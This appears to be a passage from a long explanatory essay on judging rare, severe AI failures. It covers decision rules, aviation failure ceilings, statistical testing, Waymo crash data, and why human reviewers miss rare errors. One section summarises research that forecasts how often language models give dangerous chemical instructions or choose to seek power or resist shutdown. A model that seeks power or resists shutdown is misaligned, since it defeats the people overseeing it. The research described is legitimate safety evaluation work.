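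Stephen Gardiner's restricted precautionary principle, which draws on John Rawls, uses maximin only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have outcomes that nobody could accept, and the threats are realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Gardiner's illustration in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is surely the sensible choice if the odds are unknown, but A might be better if the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million.

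Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to the pumps as described, because the hospital knows the odds. If the one-in-a-million figure were just the vendor's guess, the principle would probably apply, and the hospital should check. It would give up only 1 unit to rule out 400 overdoses.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton draws the opposite conclusion about remote disasters in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Part of the case rests on the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected payout is infinite, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, though half of all players receive only $2. Assuming that extra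 money is worth less to people the richer they are solves this version, but the problem returns if the prizes are in units of value instead of dollars.

If the hospital ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, it should never check the pumps. The check is a loss of 1 unit under all five rules, but the loss from skipping it varies greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Loss from skipping the check | Choice | Check if the disaster would cost more than |
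|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.8 units | Skip | 1,000,000 units |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases | 80 units | Check | 10,000 units |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(q) = q² | 1.6 units | Check | 500,000 units |
| Maximin | 800,000 units | Check | 1 unit |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | 0 units | Skip | No amount is enough |

### When every option carries a risk

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to precaution. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation of any activity that might cause harm, even without good evidence that it will. But regulating and doing nothing might also cause harm, so the principle forbids every option. For example, the new pump settings might be dangerous, but so might keeping the old ones while the hospital checks the new ones, so the principle forbids both waiting and going ahead.

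Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. They argue that most versions cover only serious threats, and that in past cases such as asbestos the risks of acting and of not acting were far from equal. This is a good reply for asbestos but a weaker one for medical AI, because a patient can die from missing correct advice as well as from following bad advice.

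Even people who favour precaution can disagree about which option it supports. Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Losing the lake would be a loss of 12 units, and the chemical would add a loss of 5 by harming animals that drink the water. Under the hospital's maximin rule, nobody would add the chemical, because the result could be a dead lake and harmed animals, a loss of 17, while leaving the lake alone would lose at most 12. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the one that would have turned out best. Adding the chemical could turn out 5 units worse than leaving the lake alone, if it fails, but leaving the lake alone could turn out 7 units worse than adding the chemical, if the chemical would have worked. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it.

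In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but now finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, expected value may itself justify removing the worst outcome. In another, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and in the remaining one, nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein sees a problem if removing the danger costs a great deal or gives up very large benefits. This brings him fairly close to Gardiner, whose second condition also says that caution should require little sacrifice.

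Managers often know a range for the failure probability, which allows a less drastic approach. Suppose the hospital knows only that the chance of a pump disaster is between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then between 1.6 and 80 units, so the check is worth doing anywhere in the range. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when regulators can at least set bounds on the values they don't know.

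If the range were 1 in 2 million to 1 in 500,000, the expected loss would be between 0.4 and 1.6 units, and break-even analysis would not settle whether to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rules for such cases. A very cautious hospital could use maximin, which means assuming the worst probability in the range, and check. A less cautious hospital could take a weighted average of the expected losses at its best estimate and at the worst probability, giving the best estimate more weight the more it trusts that estimate. If its best estimate were one in a million, the hospital should check unless that estimate gets more than 75% of the weight. The second rule seems better for most decisions about AI, since it adds caution when the evidence is poor without ignoring good evidence.

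### When the probability is a guess

Poor evidence is a problem for expected harm too. Suppose someone suggests a one-in-a-trillion chance that faulty pump settings start a chain of events costing 10¹⁵ units. The expected loss from skipping the check jumps from 0.8 to about 1,001 units, and nearly all of it depends on a number nobody can test. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the term "fanaticism" for the view behind such results, which holds that a tiny chance of a prize is always better than a certain good if the prize is large enough. The same reasoning applies to losses.

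Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, so rounding it down to zero is sometimes justified. Here the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. The argument is a good reason to ignore an imagined chain of events, but not a one-in-a-million failure whose probability engineers have calculated from measured failure rates.

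Jeroen Hopster notes broad agreement that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, which Gardiner's fourth condition also requires. But a threat can be realistic even if nobody can estimate its probability. Daniel Farber warns that leaving out such catastrophes can seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis, and supports describing them as scenarios. The hospital could then consider a plausible software fault without inventing a probability for it.

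Always ignoring small probabilities would be a cleaner solution, but it has its own problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas explain why any rule has to accept something unattractive. A version of their argument for losses starts with a certain loss. Suppose its probability falls by a tenth and its size grows a thousandfold, which most people would consider worse. After 132 such changes, the probability is below one in a million and the loss is astronomical. Anyone who thinks every change made things worse should prefer the original, certain loss to the tiny chance of an astronomical one. To avoid that conclusion, they must say that some change didn't make things worse, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C.

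### Small risks repeated many times

Ignoring small risks is hardest to defend when people take them repeatedly. If each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each use of an AI system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% over a million uses and 95% over 3 million. A manager who ignores the risk each time will probably see a disaster over that many uses.

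The answer under this approach also depends on how the manager groups the decisions. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the hospital would ignore the risk from a single pump update. Eleven updates together have a risk of about 11 in a million, which is above the cut-off, although the pumps are no more dangerous than before. Using expected harm gives the same answer for one update as for a million. Checking a million updates would cost 1 million units and prevent an expected loss of 800,000, so the hospital should skip the checks in either case.

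A similar problem can arise within a single use. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random from −1 up to some enormous number. The game is plainly worth playing, but each payout is so improbable that someone who ignored improbable outcomes one by one would ignore them all. To the same person, an AI with 10,000 separate ways to fail, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would seem perfectly safe even though it would fail about 1% of the time.

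*Against the de minimis principle* concludes that a theory of how people should decide should not include a cut-off below which they can ignore small probabilities. The paper argues that such a cut-off can permit people to ignore risks as serious as someone's certain death. If one bottle in a batch of a million contains poison, each customer's risk is tiny, but someone will die once customers have drunk the whole batch. A cut-off that avoids this problem is too demanding for people with limited information to apply.

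Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to defend the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore by using "normic risk" instead of probability. Normic risk depends, roughly, on how abnormal an event would be given the evidence. A particular ticket winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because it wouldn't need a special explanation. The same seems true of an error by an AI known to err at random, so even Smith's approach may not justify ignoring such an error.

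CVaR also gives different answers for one decision and for many. For a single pump update, CVaR at the 1% level is 100 times the expected loss. For a billion independent updates, it is about 8% higher than the expected loss, and the hospital should skip the checks. Expected harm works best in this situation because the risks have largely averaged out.

### Faults that every copy shares

Copies of the same AI model may not fail independently. They have the same parameters, so an input that misleads one may mislead all of them. A faulty update can also reach every customer on the same day. At one extreme, each of a million uses has its own one-in-a-million chance of failure, while at the other, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a shared fault that makes every use fail.

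| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Average number of failures if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR at the 1% level, in failures | 4.4 | 100 |

The expected loss is the same in both cases if a million failures do a million times the harm of one. That assumption is doubtful for severe failures. A city's hospitals might save most overdose victims who arrive one at a time, but they could not treat a million at once. Each failure then does more harm when many others happen with it, so a calculation based on the harm from an isolated failure will be too low. A better estimate would count the joint disaster as a separate kind of failure with its own L.

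When a shared fault appears gradually, staff who notice the first failure can withdraw the system before it fails the same way elsewhere. They can't do this if the fault affects every copy at once, or if nobody recognises the early failures. Releasing an update to a few hospitals first can therefore reduce the worst possible loss, even if it doesn't make the model more accurate.

A checker that shares a model's faults also catches fewer of its errors. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, and an independent checker misses one in 1,000 of those errors. A dangerous error then gets through once in a million cases. If the checker is instead a copy of the model and misses one in ten of the errors, a dangerous error gets through once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often.

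### A maximum rate for each level of severity

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may occur. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures by severity and gives an approximate limit for each class.

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
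| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited catastrophic system failures to one in 10 million hours overall. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each condition to occur at most once in a billion hours.

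This method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail and estimate how often each failure will happen. The FAA admits that data on component failures are seldom precise, and asks engineers to allow for that cautiously. For a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, engineers cannot even make the list, and it is also difficult to show by testing that failures are rare enough.

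The arithmetic also works only if failures are independent, so the FAA does not rely on the ceilings alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it counts multiple failures as one unless engineers can show they are independent. For the pumps, this rule would require a safeguard that doesn't share the AI's faults, which excludes another copy of the model.

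Unlike expected harm, a ceiling doesn't account for the benefits of a system or the cost of making it safer. Suppose a new autopilot would cause one fatal crash in every 100 million flight hours but prevent ten. Airlines should adopt it if they judge by expected harm, but its crash rate is ten times the ceiling. A system may also meet the ceiling even though a cheap check would make it safer. And the catastrophic class doesn't distinguish between two deaths and 300.

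Despite these drawbacks, ceilings have advantages when a vendor estimates the benefits and other people bear the risk. A vendor can't justify a dangerous product by promising enough convenience to enough customers. Regulators also need only assign each failure to a severity class, rather than decide how many minor errors equal one death, though a vendor may still argue for a milder class.

For AI, regulators would also have to decide what to count. If the hospital changes its pump settings once every 1,000 hours, a one-in-a-million risk per change is one in a billion per hour, which just meets the aviation ceiling. If it changes them every hour, the hourly risk is 1,000 times the ceiling. For a chatbot service that answered a billion questions a day, a limit of one in a billion per answer would still allow one catastrophe a day on average. Regulators would do better to start as their predecessors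 did with Concorde, by setting a limit for all catastrophes together and dividing it among the expected uses and the ways each could go wrong.

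## How can anyone learn the failure rate of a system that seldom fails?

A limit on severe failures is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Evaluators can test the system on many cases, and users can learn from using it. But if a system fails once in 20,000 cases, nearly everyone who tries it will see no failures. Evaluators can at least calculate how high the failure rate could still be when their tests find no failures.

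### The rule of three

Suppose that each test case has the same, independent chance p of a severe failure. The chance of getting through n cases without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made so clean a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives n × p ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call the result, p ≈ 3 ÷ n, the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 20,000 cases therefore takes about 60,000 cases without one. A clean record of that length is convincing because a system that failed at a rate of 1 in 20,000 would, on average, have failed three times.

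The "95% confidence" that evaluators attach to such a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is safe, but that chance also depends on how plausible it was that the system was safe before the test.

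Safe systems can easily fail the test. System B, from the earlier example, makes a grave error once in 100,000 cases, which is a fifth of the limit, but it would have only a 55% chance of getting through 60,000 cases without one. If it made one grave error, the evaluator would need about 95,000 cases in all to support the same claim.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. If graders notice only 60% of them, the evaluator needs 100,000 apparently clean cases instead of 60,000. The cases also have to resemble real use. Suppose again that System A's grave errors all fall among doses for children, which make up 1% of its work. A random sample of 60,000 cases would contain about 600 children's doses, and only those could reveal the errors. An evaluator who suspected children's doses could test 600 of them and skip the other 59,400 cases, but one who suspected adult doses and tested only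 those would find no grave errors, however long the testing went on.

### Where testing runs out

A large hospital could manage to grade sixty thousand cases, but it is impractical to test whether a system meets the aviation ceiling of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the workaround of having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. The vote is as reliable as calculated only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that by testing either.

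Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after a few thousand hours of testing must have been nearly that confident before the testing began.

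Zhao and colleagues offer a cautious way to use what assessors can reasonably believe before testing starts. The assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that a driverless car meets an engineering target of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then makes the least favourable assumption about everything the assessor left unsaid. In effect, it assumes that a car that misses the target is only just worse than the limit, which makes such a car as hard as possible to detect.

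If an assessor is 90% confident before the road test that the car meets its target, the odds start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. For deaths, 69 million miles without one are enough, because a car with the human death rate would have less than an even chance of driving that far without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. The standard calculation, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million.

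The same assumptions would cut the 60,000 cases in the medical example to about 15,000, or raise them to about 104,000. The confident assessor needs far fewer cases, but must have grounds for that confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it doesn't rely on machine learning. A chatbot that gives medical advice usually has no such system. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the original target, no matter how much failure-free driving is recorded.

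### What driverless cars have shown so far

The figure of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and the rule of three gives the distance as three divided by that rate. To cover it without a death, a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years.

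Milder crashes are much easier to study because they happen far more often than severe ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) estimated that the driverless-taxi company's 6.1 million miles of testing with trained operators aboard were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity crashes. Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal since, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND distance.

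Those miles are enough to answer the question for injuries in general, at least on the streets where the cars operate. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. They were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Based on the published rates, that means three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the top of the 95% range for the true figure, about nine crashes, is less than a sixth of the human number.

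Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three cities, meaning it recorded none, but the strength of that evidence differs considerably from city to city.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance that a driver at the human rate would have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
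| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

A clean record starts to be convincing at three expected crashes. Austin has just passed that mark, and Atlanta hasn't reached it. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reported an earlier update that put Atlanta's expected number at 1.2. With that number, an ordinary driver would have matched Waymo's zero crashes there about 30% of the time.

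Waymo's death rate is still uncertain, because its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Supporting the claim that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or another twelve years at the 4 million miles a week that CleanTechnica gives. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorways, which Waymo leaves out, and counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles' involvement in crashes.

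The comparisons for injuries have weaknesses too. Nobody knows exactly how many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for injuries of any severity. Waymo's main cities get little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is fair for judging what the taxis replace, but less fair for a sober person deciding whether to drive home. Still, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found a similar pattern. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

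Few other AI systems have failure data as good as that for self-driving cars. Car crashes are hard to miss, regulators require companies to report them, and there are decades of data on human driving for comparison. All of these advantages may be missing when a hospital uses AI to draft prescriptions.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean case alike, whether the system was nowhere near failing or avoided failure by luck. Evaluators can sometimes distinguish the two in language models. A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that each query in a small test produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use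 the riskiest queries to predict how high this probability will get among the far larger number of queries that users will send.

The prediction relies on a regularity in the extremes. Take the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a batch, and take its negative logarithm. As the batch grows, this number tends to shrink by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in size. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The negative logarithm has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving, the forecast looks like this:

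| Queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6 |

In this invented case, an evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. The evaluator could then have used the rule of three to put an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, with no sign that some user would soon find a query that produces a failure one time in six.

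Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with results from batches of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the riskiest.

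Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. The researchers also tried it on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, varying the instructions that gave the model different jobs. When no instructions in the sample had led the model to choose the bad option, the method's forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18.

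This improves on waiting for failures, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. People trying to break a model will switch approaches when one fails, and ordinary users will find new uses for the model. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in query volume, while a popular service handles billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has tested this. A tenfold error can easily reverse a decision about whether to check. The method seems better suited to finding which dangers deserve more testing than to certifying that a system is safe.

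Evaluators can also search for failures directly by rewriting prompts until the system fails. This can show that a failure is possible, which is useful, but not how often it occurs. The search may turn up a failure so contrived that no user would ever trigger it, or miss a common one because evaluators tried the wrong prompts.

### When the system or its work changes

All these calculations assume that the system tested is the one people will use. Developers update AI models often, and after each update the old record may no longer apply. Suppose a hospital's AI handles 10,000 cases a month and the vendor replaces the model every month. No version handles more than 10,000 cases, so even if it never fails, the rule of three gives a bound no lower than 3 in 10,000, which is six times the limit of 1 in 20,000. The hospital could go years without a failure and still be unable to show that the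 current version meets the limit.

Discarding the whole record at each update is too strict, since most updates probably change little, but it is hard to say how much should carry over. Zhao and colleagues point out that a death during testing would force a redesign, which could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. A separate safety system also helps, because its reliability may stay roughly constant while the model changes. Still, a new model can fail in ways the safety system was not built to catch.

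When failures are frequent enough, analysts can follow the trend. Zhao and colleagues did this with 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from its self-driving cars. They fitted several models of how software improves, checked how well each would have predicted later months, and used past errors to correct the forecasts. But takeovers are a poor measure of danger. Drivers who have come to trust the car may intervene less, so the count can fall without the car becoming any safer, and a company judged on the count has a reason to discourage interventions. There is too little data on deaths to fit any trend.

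The cases a system handles can change while the model stays the same. If a system with a spotless record starts to receive a new kind of case that makes up 1% of its work, and it fails severely on 1 in 100 of those cases, its overall rate of severe failure is now at least 1 in 10,000. That is twice the limit, and no number of old cases would have revealed it. Waymo's serious-crash record has the same gap, because millions of miles without a serious crash in Los Angeles are weak evidence about how its cars would perform in a blizzard.

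### What users learn from experience

Most people never see a test report and learn about an AI system by using it, which can mislead them when failures are rare. Suppose System A makes a grave error once in 20,000 cases, and a doctor consults it ten times a day for 250 working days. The doctor has an 88% chance of seeing no grave errors that year. The other 12% of such doctors will see at least one in 2,500 cases, which makes the system look at least eight times as dangerous as it is. Averaged over all such doctors, the observed error rate would be about right, but nearly nine in ten of them would have seen no reason to worry.

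Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev demonstrated the effect on choices in 2004, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Some participants read the odds of each gamble, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons that drew outcomes at random. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and those who sampled chose as if they were less likely. Much of the difference came from small samples. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. The rare outcomes in that experiment were far more common than one in 20,000, so the problem should be worse for users of a very reliable AI.

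Telling people the failure rate might therefore help, though it could lead some to reject a system that would serve them well. A hospital can also pool its doctors' experience. Forty doctors using System A as above would together encounter about five grave errors a year, enough for the hospital to know that something was wrong if the doctors noticed and reported them.

People may not notice when an AI fails, since they often ask it about things they can't judge for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right,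 right half the time or always wrong, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer. The second experiment was identical except that the students never learned the correct answers.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. It also made the last question harder to get wrong, because the adviser now had to talk each student out of the correct answer they had felt surest about. The fourth compared AI advisers with human ones and gave all participants feedback. The table shows how often participants settled on the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

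| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. (The ten-point gap in its favour in the third experiment could easily be chance.) With feedback, people adjusted, mostly by losing trust they had started with. But in the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded 61% of students on questions where their confidence was low. About 40% would have switched by chance.

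In the second experiment, students without feedback still rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to follow it in the last conversation.

These advisers were trying to persuade, which most AI products aren't built to do, and three of the four experiments used psychology students. None of the experiments tested an adviser that is nearly always right. But the extreme differences in quality between advisers should have made learning easy, and people still needed to be told the answers. Even that feedback would not be enough to learn about a rare failure, because four rounds of it, or 400, would almost always confirm that System A was right.

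### How trust responds to an error

Researchers have often found that people abandon an algorithm after a minor mistake that they would forgive in a human adviser, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. A sharp reaction can be reasonable when the failure is severe. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a system fails gravely once in 1,000 cases or once in 20,000. A thousand cases without a grave failure should shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 2.6, whereas a single grave failure among the thousand should shift them towards the higher rate by a factor of nearly eight.

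People seem to react too little to the number of errors, at least when errors are common. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them some reason to bid low at every failure rate, but that doesn't explain why four extra failures in ten lowered the average bid by only 6 cents instead of 20.

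Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple work is harder to predict. The difference, 23 cents versus 25 cents, was too small to distinguish from chance.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust depended on how bad an AI's mistake was and when it came, as well as on accuracy. The 364 participants played military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. For most of them, it made one mistake, which was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. The order of results mattered especially in the lower-stakes setting, and Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a demonstration to end well. The experiment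 measured trust, not reliance, and it can't show how people respond when an AI misses a real threat, because all the mistakes were false alarms.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied misses. Participants watched sequences of images from beside railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated the AI's performance. The AI missed some people who were hard to see and others who were in plain view. Ratings depended on how plausible the mistakes were and how many images they affected. They depended most on where people stood in relation to the tracks, even though Müller had told participants explicitly that the AI couldn't judge danger and that its only job was to find people.

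This is a bias if the ratings should reflect only correctness, because every missed person then counts equally. Participants' ratings make more sense as a judgment of expected harm, since missing someone on the tracks can kill them. But they were rating how well the AI detects people, so a person's position matters only if it affects the AI's chance of seeing them. If it doesn't, a miss on the platform is just as much evidence as a miss on the tracks that the AI will one day miss someone on the tracks. An auditor who ignores the harmless misses therefore loses most of the available evidence about the deadly ones.

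## Can people who watch a reliable AI catch its rare mistakes?

People can catch some of a reliable AI's mistakes, but they usually catch a smaller share as the mistakes become rarer. The catch rate, d, therefore depends on the failure probability, p. A manager who measures d while a system fails often, and then upgrades to a more reliable model, may overestimate the share of the new model's mistakes that people will catch.

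Psychologists have found three mechanisms behind this. They can occur together, but each arises in different conditions and affects a different part of the task.

| Mechanism | What brings it on | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching for infrequent signals | Attention |
| Low-prevalence effect | Rare targets, even with unlimited time to look | How much evidence people need before reporting a target, and how soon they give up |
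| Complacency | A machine that seldom fails, usually alongside other work | How often people look |

### Attention fades with time on watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied radar operators, whose job was to spot faint and infrequent signals. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more of the double jumps as the session went on. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, review later work and report that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

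People likely miss rare mistakes because staying alert is tiring, even when there is almost nothing to do, and because bored people start thinking about something else. Both are a problem for drivers who supervise partly automated cars. One such car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles.

Long sessions usually include long waits between events, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes people perform worse. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) separated them by varying the wait throughout a 90-minute session. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot and judged whether its actions were correct. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, even after accounting for time already spent in the session. The longest wait was only 92 seconds, however, whereas a reviewer may wait months for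 a serious AI failure.

The vigilance decrement is probably a smaller problem for people who review documents or images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that someone who looked away from Mackworth's dial lost the signal for good, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. In a study of more than a million women's breast screenings, radiologists' detection rate did not fall as they spent longer on the task. But even a fresh reviewer with plenty of time can miss things because they are rare.

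### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants searched pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for a tool, and could look for as long as they liked. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Researchers usually explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. A stricter criterion produces more misses but fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made the criterion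 much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when unremarkable results go unpublished.

People also stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies found that most misses happened because participants gave up before their eyes had reached the target.

A stricter criterion makes sense if all errors are equally bad. When only 1 picture in 100 contains a tool, an ambiguous shape is probably something else, and people are more accurate if they say so. But by Elkan's rule, someone looking for a lethal dose should report it even when it is quite unlikely. High stakes seem to help, but not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that rarity influenced people more than reward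 when the two conflicted.

The effect was larger in experiments where participants found out after every picture whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. But people also need feedback to learn how good an AI is. Giving it as a summary after a block of cases may avoid the problem, though Caruso and colleagues had evidence from only one publication.

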